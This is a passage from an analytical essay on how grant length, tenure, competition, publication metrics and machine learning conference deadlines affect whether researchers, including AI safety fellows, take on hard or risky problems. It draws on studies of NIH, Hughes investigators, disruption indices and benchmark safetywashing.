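Random assignment lets us be fairly confident that the length of a hypothetical grant has a small effect on professors' stated plans, mostly on their emphasis on speed. It does not show that professors would act on those plans. Ticking "riskier projects" on a survey does not commit a professor to anything, and each professor decided what counted as risky. Researchers who have to find their next salary might act more cautiously than they answered, and those who really had ten years of funding might gradually become bolder than they expected. An hour-long session with a $100 prize cannot reproduce either situation.

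A fellowship programme could run a more realistic test by drawing lots to guarantee some fellows three months of funding and others a year, and telling them which before they chose a project. Experts who did not know each fellow's grant length could judge whether the project addressed a hard problem or a proxy for one. Following the fellows for several years would also reveal any selection effect.

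The number of fellows needed depends on the size of the effect. Doubling a grant's length reduced professors' emphasis on speed from 36% to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the trial would need about 2,200 people in each group, or roughly seven times the estimated technical workforce in AI safety. But if a longer term raised the share of fellows on hard problems from 20% to 50%, about 40 in each group would be enough. Critics who think short terms are the main reason newcomers avoid hard problems predict an effect closer to the larger one, which a programme could test for over a few cohorts.

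## Comparisons of scientists under long and short horizons

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares the careers of biologists whose funders treated early failure very differently, to see whether the biologists behaved as Manso's model predicts. The funding was real, unlike that in Myers and Tham's survey, but it was not awarded at random.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

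The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a private American funder that appoints biomedical scientists as investigators while they stay at their universities. Appointments lasted five years, and the first review was lenient. Investigators who failed a review received two more years of funding to wind down their work. The institute funded people rather than projects, so investigators could change research direction. Eminent scientists gave them feedback at reviews.

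The standard NIH grant, the R01, usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project. Reviewers judged the first renewal as strictly as any later one, and funding stopped if they rejected it.

Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's work changed after the appointments.

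Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The subject keywords on their papers were newer and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

### Whether selection or money explains the gap

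The Hughes investigators may have done better because the institute is good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work. Weighting the prize winners by their past records adjusts for differences that show up in those records, but a selection committee also reads proposals and hears candidates speak. Azoulay and colleagues answer that rising stars should have had fewer flops after their appointment, whereas the Hughes investigators had more. They take this as a sign that the investigators were choosing riskier projects.

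The rise in flops is weaker evidence of boldness than it first appears, because the investigators published more papers overall. Suppose a comparable scientist publishes 100 papers, of which ten are flops and one is in the top 1%. By these estimates, a Hughes investigator would publish 139 papers, with 13 or 14 flops and about two in the top 1%. The share of flops would hardly change, while the share of top papers would rise by about two-fifths. If the investigators had only become bolder, both shares should have risen. Some failed projects probably never became papers, though, so the true failure rate could have risen without showing up in the publication record.

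Money is harder to rule out, because Hughes support was generous and a better-equipped laboratory can publish more and better papers without taking more risks. Money alone is a weaker explanation for the change in topics, though a richer laboratory can also afford to enter a new area. The appointment combined a longer term with more freedom, money and prestige, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It is therefore better evidence for the effect of the whole appointment than for what two extra years would do.

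### Which grants NIH reviewers renew

The Hughes comparison suggests that one funder encouraged more risk-taking than another. But it does not confirm many scientists' belief that NIH reviewers punish risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* NIH grantees might have played safe because they expected reviewers to punish risk, even if reviewers did not. Intense competition for grants could also push them toward projects that pay off quickly. Finding out whether reviewers punish risk requires evidence about who gets funded.

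Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to renewal. They had no access to rejected first applications, so they studied which funded scientists won renewal. They used the papers each grant produced to measure risk in four ways. For each measure, the table shows how far the renewal rate at each end of the scale was from the rate in the middle, in percentage points, after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants.

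| What counted as risky | Lowest tenth of the scale | Highest tenth of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 |
| A paper that later work cites without citing its sources | +8.9 | −2.2 |
| Topics far from the investigator's own earlier work | +4.1 | −2.8 |
| Topics that no other grantee in the same area was studying | +2.7 | −1.3 |

On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost. The researchers measured novelty by how recently a paper's combinations of topics had first appeared in biomedicine, and found that it raised the chance of renewal about as much as risk lowered it. A scientist who moves early into a subject the whole field finds exciting can do novel work without taking much risk. Reviewers who say they welcome new ideas may therefore be right, even though scientists who leave their own speciality or ignore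 their peers' interests do worse.

These figures roughly show the size of the selection effect in a real funding system. On the first measure, about 51% of the safest grants and 42% of the riskiest won renewal. If the two groups started out equal, about 54 risky grants would remain for every 100 safe ones after three renewals. With the invented renewal rates used earlier to illustrate Wentworth's selection model, 0.8 and 0.15, fewer than one would remain. Selection at NIH was much weaker than in that example, but it accumulated, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty faded at later renewals.

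The comparison leaves out the grants that matter most to Wentworth's argument. A grant with no publications has no score on these measures, so the data exclude scientists who spent the whole term on a hard problem without publishing. The penalty in the table therefore applies only to risky work that led to at least one publication. The sample is also limited to scientists who had already won funding once, and the boldest applicants may never have done so.

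Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that the penalty on risk was too large, though some penalty could be sensible because some risky projects are bad. On most measures, the penalty was heavier for people on their first such grant and for more novel research, where reviewers have the least reason to be confident that a project will disappoint. Among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones also generally went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that they had to meet a higher standard. On the first measure, this advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for how productive the original grant had been.

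They describe all these results as associations. Reviewers may have seen weaknesses that publication records do not show, and some scientists may have chosen not to apply for renewal. Even so, investigators who made a risky change of direction that had been approved in their original proposal faced a similar penalty at the end of the term to those who had not announced their change.

### Before and after tenure

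A university judges an academic for tenure on a fixed date, usually after about six years. Tenure makes the job permanent, so the academic no longer faces that deadline. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines before and after tenure. They set out three possible effects: tenure might select productive researchers, encourage them to work hard until they get it and less hard afterwards, or free them to attempt riskier work.

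The data give some support to each. Publication rates rose steeply on the tenure track and peaked just before tenure. They then stayed near that peak in ten disciplines, including physics, and fell in the other five. The drop was larger in fields such as mathematics and sociology. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and continuing grants keep laboratories productive after their leaders have tenure. A tenured laboratory head still has students who need papers and funders who want results, so tenure does not remove the group's other deadlines.

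Researchers' work also became more novel after tenure, combining ideas that rarely appear together, and their most novel papers tended to come in this period. Academics seem to take more chances once their jobs are safe, as critics of short career clocks would expect. However, during the years studied, researchers in all 15 disciplines published more papers in the top 5% by citations before tenure than after.

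Part of that decline may be unrelated to risk. Universities tend to grant tenure after a strong run of papers, and a strong run is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Tenured academics also take on more administration. Tripodi and colleagues found that the changes came at tenure even when people received it at different career ages, and that researchers in places without tenure did not show the same break. This makes ageing an unlikely explanation, but universities may still have picked people at their peak. This kind of comparison also cannot include researchers who were denied tenure, whose later work might have looked different.

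The Hughes investigators also moved into new topics, but they produced more top papers. One possible reason is that they faced another review in five years, with a prestigious appointment at stake, whereas tenured professors keep their jobs regardless. That would fit Manso's model, which combines tolerance of early failure with a large later reward. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the researchers' calibre and funding.

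### Racing in structural biology

A rival can impose a deadline as effectively as a funder can. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Each deposit includes objective measures of how well the protein model fits the experimental data, which lets researchers separate the quality of the work from the importance of the question.

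Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, which they call its potential. Structures near the top of the range of potential were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those near the bottom. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and they were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

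High-potential proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even if nobody rushed. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to map as many proteins as possible and cared less about publishing first. These groups' work was also somewhat worse on high-potential proteins than on others, but the decline was smaller than for other teams, and they took slightly longer over these proteins. By this comparison, competition led other teams to finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

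A survey experiment found a similar pattern. Structural biologists who imagined that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined having no competitors. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Across the ten fields in the full survey, which did not include computer science, competition consistently shortened the planned time, and it reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted responded, and their answers were hypothetical, so the survey is best read as support for the database results.

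Later teams repaired most of the damage done by the race, but the repairs were expensive. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and repeating the experiment, which costs roughly $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimated the total cost of these repeats since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on how they counted. Yet losing a race did less harm to a team than the hurry might suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention.

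Competition drew structural biologists toward the most important problems, and the harm came from their haste. Critics of short terms in AI safety worry about a different failure. The structural genomics groups also show that scientists can work quickly without rushing to beat a rival. They deposited their structures about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their work was at least as good. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, which accounts for some of the difference.

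### What carries over to AI safety

Five years is not especially long in biology, where the average structural biology team outside the genomics groups took 1.7 years to get from collecting its data to depositing the structure. If an AI safety experiment takes six weeks, a researcher with a one-year grant could run eight in a row and recover from several failures. That year might give as much room for exploration as a Hughes appointment gives a biologist. A ten-week fellowship gives much less room than an ordinary NIH grant, because a fellow whose first idea fails in week six has only four weeks to try another.

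This calculation makes short grants look better than they are if projects take six weeks because researchers choose projects that fit the grants. A grant of a year or two could still plausibly provide most of the benefits of the Hughes appointments for empirical work on current models, but the evidence from biology gives no reason to think a year is enough for a problem with no agreed starting point.

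The scientists in these studies also differ from AI safety fellows. Hughes investigators had outstanding records before they received funding that tolerated failure, and the scientists in the NIH sample were on average almost 19 years past their final degree. Only about 40% of the papers they published during a grant came from that grant, so most had other work to fall back on. A fellow usually has one project and a short record. The heavier penalty on new NIH investigators suggests that selection against risk could be stronger among fellows, but it also shows why funders hesitate to give newcomers several years of freedom, since they have little evidence about who would use it well.

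Hill and Stein's result on racing probably applies to some parts of AI safety research. They argue that it depends on researchers agreeing about which projects are promising, losing something by finishing second, and producing better work when they take longer. A team testing a well-known safety method on a newly released model meets all three conditions. It can finish sooner by trying fewer models or skipping a comparison with simpler methods. Researchers on hard theoretical problems often disagree about which approaches are promising, so they face less competition, and extra months may not improve their work at all. Where racing happens, the damage depends on how easily others can build on the result. Another team can add models to a published evaluation with little work, but if the test itself measures the wrong thing, they may have to start again.

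None of these studies measures whether a scientist worked on the right problem. Hughes investigators changed topics and wrote more highly cited papers, but a scientist can change to an easier topic. In AI safety, a popular benchmark can also receive more citations than a partial answer to a hard question. A programme that copied the Hughes terms could therefore see the same gains even if none of its researchers moved from proxies to the underlying problems.

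People are often advised to do low-risk work first and turn to harder questions once they have a secure job. The tenure results give this advice some support, since academics do seem to become more adventurous after tenure. But a PhD of nearly six years followed by a tenure track of about the same length would postpone the harder questions by more than a decade. A researcher who expects human-level AI before then would get that security too late to use it.

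## Publication data on incremental and novel research

Publication databases cover tens of millions of papers, far more than any study comparing careers. Researchers use them to estimate how common unusual work is, how much credit it earns and how soon. These estimates bear on the third link in the critics' argument, that work on hard problems rarely produces a recognisable result in time. No database records how hard or important a problem was, so researchers measure novelty instead.

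### Measures of novelty and disruption

One way to measure a paper's novelty is to look at its references. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes a 2017 study in which Wang, Veugelers and Stephan scored papers by how far they drew on combinations of references that no earlier paper had used. Another method counts a paper as novel if it is the first to link two topics.

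The disruption index, or CD index, depends on what later researchers do with a paper. It covers later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite either the paper or something in its reference list:

CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has displaced the work it built on, because later researchers no longer cite that work.

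If 10 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 4 cite it together with one of its references, and 6 cite only the references, its score is (10 − 4) / 20, or 0.3. If the paper also cited a famous article that 980 other papers cite in the same period, and nothing else changed, its score would fall to (10 − 4) / 1,000, or 0.006, although the research is identical. Many AI safety papers cite at least one very widely cited machine learning paper, so they would score close to zero whatever they contributed.

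High disruption scores can also mislead. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post, describes a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors. They found that high scores in the social sciences seldom marked breakthroughs, and more often reflected relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignored each other. An alignment paper could likewise score well by renaming an old idea and leaving out the earlier literature.

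### What risky projects earn in biomedical chemistry

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals biomedical researchers had studied together. They counted a link whenever an article mentioned two chemicals, then checked whether earlier work had made the same link. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

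These shares barely changed in 25 years, even though untried links went from 22 times as numerous as known ones in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Foster and his co-authors conclude that scientists were increasingly focusing on established knowledge. But Petersen (2022), in *Evolution of biomedical innovation*, found that researchers were trying a growing share of the possible combinations of subject keywords in 25 million biomedical articles. The choice of vocabulary probably explains part of the difference, since the number of chemicals in Foster's study grew about tenfold, whereas Petersen's keywords come from a list that experts maintain.

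Foster and colleagues also compared average citations for articles published between 1983 and 2002. They calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to earn as many citations, on average, as a conservative one.

| Type of article | Average citations | Break-even chance of success, relative to a conservative project |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| At least one new link, no new chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
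| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If conservative projects led to a publication 90% of the time, a project on a new chemical would need to do so about 58% of the time to be worth choosing for the citations. Foster and colleagues judged that risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often in practice. They couldn't measure the rate directly because failed projects leave no publication to count.

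Their calculation also leaves out time. Articles with a new chemical received 1.54 times as many citations as conservative ones, so a project of that kind that takes more than 1.54 times as long as a conservative one receives fewer citations per year of work, even if it is equally likely to succeed. For articles with only a new link, the threshold is 1.31. Many hard problems surely take longer than that, so anyone judged on citations per year would do better to avoid them. This argument is plausible but untested, because publication records do not show how long each project took.

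Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for such recognition. But prize winners are people whose risky work succeeded, so their careers are a poor guide to how often such work succeeds. A scientist can also fit an occasional risky project between safe papers over a thirty-year career, which a fellow with a single project cannot do.

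### Late credit, crowded fields and older ideas

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers tend to win recognition late, so citation counts taken after two or three years will undervalue them. This should matter more for long career clocks than for short ones. Hardly anyone has citations at the end of a ten-week fellowship, so mentors have to judge the work itself. By the time a university decides on tenure, a candidate's early papers have had years to collect citations, but the counts may still undervalue the most novel ones.

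Johan Chu and James Evans reported in 2021 that the most-cited papers change more slowly in large fields than in smaller ones. One likely reason is that readers who cannot keep up with new papers rely on well-known ones. Machine learning seems exposed to the same problem because submissions are growing rapidly. If so, new ideas would have trouble getting attention, and giving researchers longer grants to develop them would not help.

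Public money may also have moved away from the newest ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), whose work Stephan and Franzoni summarise, dated each biomedical paper by the newest idea it built on and calculated how many papers in each age group had NIH support. Among papers from 2010 to 2014, support was more common for ideas of middling age than for very new or very old ones. Papers from the 1990s did not show this pattern. Reviewers may have become more cautious, or scientists with the newest ideas may have found money elsewhere. Published papers are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and NIH does not release unfunded proposals.

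This can be consistent with Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that NIH renewed novel grants more often, since the caution could come at the first application. Stephan and Franzoni describe a similar pattern at the European Research Council, which exists to fund high-risk work. Applicants with a history of novel research were less likely to win its grants, but this result held up only in the programme for early-career researchers. If the same is true of AI safety funders, novelty would reduce the chance of funding most for newcomers, who also have the shortest terms.

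### The dispute over declining disruption

The most famous and most disputed result from publication data comes from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), which applied the disruption index to 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. Average scores fell by around 90%, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). An earlier version of the 2023 paper, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), found that the steepest declines for papers came before 1970 and that titles increasingly combined words that earlier titles had already used together.

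In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the falling averages to papers with no recorded references. For these papers B and C are both zero, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. The original data contained about 970,000 papers with that score. A fault in the plotting software had hidden them from a chart, but they still counted toward the averages. When Holst and his co-authors removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. They then checked 100 papers without recorded references against a second database and found that 93 did have references. They concluded that the falling averages mostly reflected better record-keeping.

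A second criticism, which would apply even if the records were perfect, is that papers now cite far more earlier work than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer reference lists raise C and push scores toward zero, as in the example of the famous reference. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles and found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

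*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues in August 2026, together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a version of that reply, Park, Leahey and Funk point out that a fifth of the records they could check in the critics' second database were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which have no references because they don't need any. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. They add that some papers without references, such as Gabor's on holography, were foundational.

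The two sides' estimates are closer than their language suggests. In the critics' own regression, allowing for papers without references shrinks the estimated fall by 2011 from 0.16 to 0.04. With the same adjustment, Park and colleagues find a fall of 0.082 by 2010 in their original data. That is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). Both comparisons are fair because most papers score near zero, so a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others. The critics have also softened their title. In the published version, according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

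Some decline therefore remains after correcting for missing references, but longer reference lists could explain much of it. INSEAD, Park's business school, counts more than 100 studies that report declining disruptiveness. Many use versions of the same index and so may share its bias, though others don't use citation data at all.

### Computer science and AI

Holst and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1.68 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010. About 182,000 had a perfect score, and 85% of those had no recorded references. Removing the papers with perfect scores again eliminated the decline. The data end before deep learning came to dominate AI research, and long before most of today's safety programmes existed.

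In their inventory of the literature, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Park and colleagues cite studies that found AI research becoming more disruptive, as they would expect in a young and fast-changing field. They also list a 2024 study by Huang and Li, which found that research on a narrow family of optimisation algorithms became less disruptive between 2009 and 2022. The trend can therefore differ greatly between specialities within computing.

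Rising scores in AI are weak evidence against the claim that frequent conference deadlines are enough to make a whole field incremental. AI would be a likely place to see that effect, but new money and faster computers could have outweighed any harm from deadlines. Databases that miss references to preprints could also inflate the scores, since AI relies on preprints. A rise across AI would also be little evidence about safety research, much of which appears on forums that citation databases do not cover.

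### Why these data seldom isolate the clock

*What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) contrasts two explanations for why US productivity growth has slowed while research has expanded. The White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, whereas many economists think discoveries have become harder to make as knowledge has accumulated. If the economists are right, incremental work could dominate even a field without deadlines, because researchers would turn to smaller questions however much time they had.

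Pressure to publish is closer to the critics' concern. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li, Tessone and Zeng, which found that more productive scientists tend to write less disruptive papers. Scientists who rush to publish may well choose safer topics or split their results into the smallest publishable pieces. But Petersen and colleagues warn that publication rates have risen over time while citation inflation has lowered disruption scores, so the two could move in opposite directions without being causally connected. Even a sound correlation wouldn't show whether the pressure came from a fixed date or from employers who count papers.

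Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that awards research funding quickly, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Those demands include preliminary data and a convincing plan, as well as results by a certain date. Stephan and Franzoni argue that recipients of NIH's two-year exploratory grants have a strong reason to publish quickly, because they commonly use the grants to prepare an application for a standard grant, and that this defeats the purpose of an exploratory grant. There is no clear evidence on whether the grants lead to riskier research.

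A better test would follow the same people as their deadlines changed. Tripodi and colleagues did something close to this and found more novel papers after tenure, but the security and status that tenure brings may also explain the difference. In AI safety, researchers could compare papers that a group finished just before a conference deadline with those it posted at other times, or fellows' projects before and during an extension.

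Such a study would still need experts to judge how important the problems are, because novelty is a poor substitute for importance. Foster's measure would classify a researcher's work as conservative even if they spent ten years finding out how one well-known chemical affects another.

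## What machine learning conference records show about deadlines and reviewers

Conference records show how long papers spend in review, how often reviewers accept them and which habits worry the organisers. Like citation data, they do not show how important a paper's problem was.

### A year in the conference cycle

The table gives the dates for a paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS reject in turn and that its authors resubmit after each rejection. The dates for ICML's reviews and decisions come from AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, and the others come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*.

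| Conference | Papers due | Reviews reach authors | Decisions | Time until the next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 6 days (ICML) |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6 days (NeurIPS) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 1 day (ICLR 2027) |

This paper is under review on 353 of the 366 days between its first ICLR deadline and its second. Its authors have more than the remaining 13 days to revise it, because reviews arrive well before decisions. NeurIPS authors saw their reviews about two months before the next ICLR deadline, and ICLR lets authors update a paper while it is under review. But a team that wanted to go straight from NeurIPS to ICLR had to register an abstract by 18 September, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions.

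Two months is long enough to test another model or add a comparison with a rival method, but seldom long enough to rethink what a project measures. A team can skip a round to do that, which adds a delay of about four months. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that waiting is harmful in AI because research often goes out of date in less than seven months and a rejected paper may no longer look novel enough when resubmitted. Even a paper that NeurIPS accepts on its first submission waits seven months, from May to December, to be presented.

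The next gap between ICLR's decisions and ICML's full-paper deadline will be wider, at just over five weeks. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives the deadline as 22 January.

Reviewers work to fixed dates too. In 2025 some NeurIPS authors asked why they could not reply when area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, raised new objections late in the process. The organisers answered in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that giving everyone a fair chance to reply would add weeks and derail conference planning.

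### Acceptance rates and resubmission

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR each accept about a quarter of their submissions. The counts below come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, from NeurIPS and from ICML (2026). For ICLR, the submission count is a round figure from STOC, the main conference on the theory of computing, and the acceptance count is from papers.cool's *ICLR.2026*.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
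|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | About 20,000 | 5,357 | About 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

If every submission had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, a paper would need four submissions on average. With deadlines four months apart, the fourth would come a year after the first. After four submissions, 32% of papers would still not have been accepted, and after eight, 10% would not have been.

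Real papers vary in their chance of acceptance. One that reviewers accept 10% of the time would need ten submissions on average, which would take three years, as long as the longest of the safety grants described earlier. Few authors would persist that long. If work on hard problems has lower odds, much of it will never appear in the conference record, though no count of such papers exists.

When acceptance is unlikely and hard to predict, authors also gain by dividing their work. Suppose a year's research could become one paper or three. If each paper had a 25% chance of acceptance in a single round, writing three would raise the author's chance of at least one acceptance from 25% to 58%. Even if splitting the work cut each paper's chance to 10%, the author would still do slightly better with three, at 27%. A student who needs one acceptance before applying for jobs thus has a reason to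 look for the least publishable unit, the smallest piece of work that reviewers will accept.

A new ICML rule for 2026 targets "thinly sliced contributions", which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues define in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Authors must treat all their own submissions to the conference as prior work, and must cite and discuss the related ones in each paper. ICML may reject every paper by an author who breaks the rule. This makes slicing riskier, but doesn't help a researcher who has spent the year on a single problem and has no result yet.

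Chen and colleagues found that AI researchers' output had more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They divided papers by the number of university faculty, so the figure describes professors and their groups, and some of the rise could come from larger groups. A paper's first author usually led the work, while its last author is typically the head of the group. First authors submit much less. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific last author had 34 submissions and the most prolific first author had seven, according to Zhong (2026) in *Position*. Fewer than 50 people were first author on more than three submissions.

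### What reviewers reward

Reviewers judge whether a paper's claims have convincing evidence and whether its findings matter. ICLR's organisers call the first judgement mostly objective and the second entirely subjective. A higher score on a known benchmark is easy to defend on both criteria, because a reviewer can check the number and other people already care about the test. How reviewers rate a partial answer to a question with no agreed test depends much more on whether they share the author's view of what matters.

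In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by having two committees independently review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed often enough that many accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. This shows that luck plays a large part in acceptance, so writing several small papers can be safer than writing one big one. The experiments do not show whether reviewers prefer tractable problems.

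The values expressed in successful papers are a more direct clue to taste. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and co-authors read highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They found that researchers mostly justified their work by qualities such as performance, generalisation and efficiency, and rarely by a need in society. This fits the complaint that machine learning favours measurable gains. However, because the papers were highly cited, the sample reflects readers' preferences as well as reviewers', and researchers may value things they do not write down.

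Evidence about what reviewers ask for is thinner. Zhong complains of reviewers who write "needs more experiments" on every paper, but offers this as common experience, without a count. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who tried the AI tool, which looks for problems that human reviewers might raise, before submitting to ICML. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% said that the feedback had prompted new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35% said that it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.

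Extra experiments can greatly improve a paper, especially if they test whether a result holds in a new setting. But ICLR authors could use the tool from 11 to 18 September, and papers were due on the 25th. That left them one to two weeks, which is better suited to running an existing test again than to designing a new one.

NeurIPS has tried to broaden the kinds of work it recognises as contributions. In 2026 it asked authors to choose a contribution type and told reviewers to judge novelty by the standards of that type, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). The types cover negative results and infrastructure, such as shared software. A safety team that spent a year showing that a promising method fails now has a recognised way to submit that finding, though reviewers may not accept such papers as readily as reports of success.

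### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A good benchmark score can satisfy reviewers even if it reveals little about safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and co-authors combined each language model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score. Models with higher scores also did better on many of the tests that researchers present as measures of safety. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

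If a truthfulness test ranked five models in the same order as their capability, except that the third and fourth changed places, the two rankings would match closely. Their rank correlation would be 0.9, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Somebody who already knew the capability ranking would learn almost nothing from the truthfulness test about which model to trust.

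A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may say fewer false things, which would benefit users. But a property that improves with every new model probably needs less help from safety researchers, so the correlation matters when they decide where to spend their time. It also matters when they design experiments. Comparing a model with and without a safety method keeps general capability roughly fixed, so researchers can learn something about the method from a higher score. They can't separate the method's effect from gains in general capability if they compare this year's model with last year's.

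Existing benchmarks suit short deadlines because the questions, scoring and earlier results are available on the first day, so deadlines plausibly increase their use. But Ren and co-authors did not examine why researchers picked the tests, and the same tests also appeal to companies that want a simple number for a product announcement.

### Whether testing catches false claims

Defenders of benchmarks can point to inflated claims that were corrected by careful measurement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collect several in *Position*. A prize-winning ICML 2022 paper claimed that a method of condensing training data protected people's privacy, but other researchers ran statistical tests and found that it did so no better than a naive alternative. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, a team re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications in 2021 and concluded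 that many of the algorithms were not the improvements reported.

These corrections were possible because the original papers made claims that others could test. A loosely worded theory of how AI systems form goals might have survived much longer. This is good evidence for part of the defenders' case, since a testable proxy at least lets researchers find out that they were wrong about the proxy.

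That can take years. Some of the reinforcement learning papers in these cases were up to six years old when the team re-examined them, and researchers had spent those years competing for misleading scores. All of the papers had passed review. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say from experience that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer.

Researchers also get little credit for corrections. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and he documented it only in Twitter posts. Schaeffer and his co-authors want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as the main one. A researcher could then take as long as a refutation needs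 and still get a recognised publication. In 2026, NeurIPS issued a separate call for reproducibility work, which partly overlaps with the proposed track.

### Routes around the main tracks

ICML and NeurIPS both invite position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. The critiques of conferences by Zhong, by Chen and colleagues, and by Schaeffer and colleagues are all position papers, and ICML published Zhong's in its 2026 proceedings. A safety researcher can use a position paper to argue that the field is neglecting a problem. The format is less useful to someone who has worked on that problem for two years and has only partial technical results.

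The journals *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* review papers whenever authors submit them, and NeurIPS lets authors present some of the accepted papers at its conference. In October, NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 such papers for this year's meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions*. The total is less than 2% of the number of papers its main track accepted in 2025. Authors may prefer conferences for their prestige, or they may like having a date to work toward.

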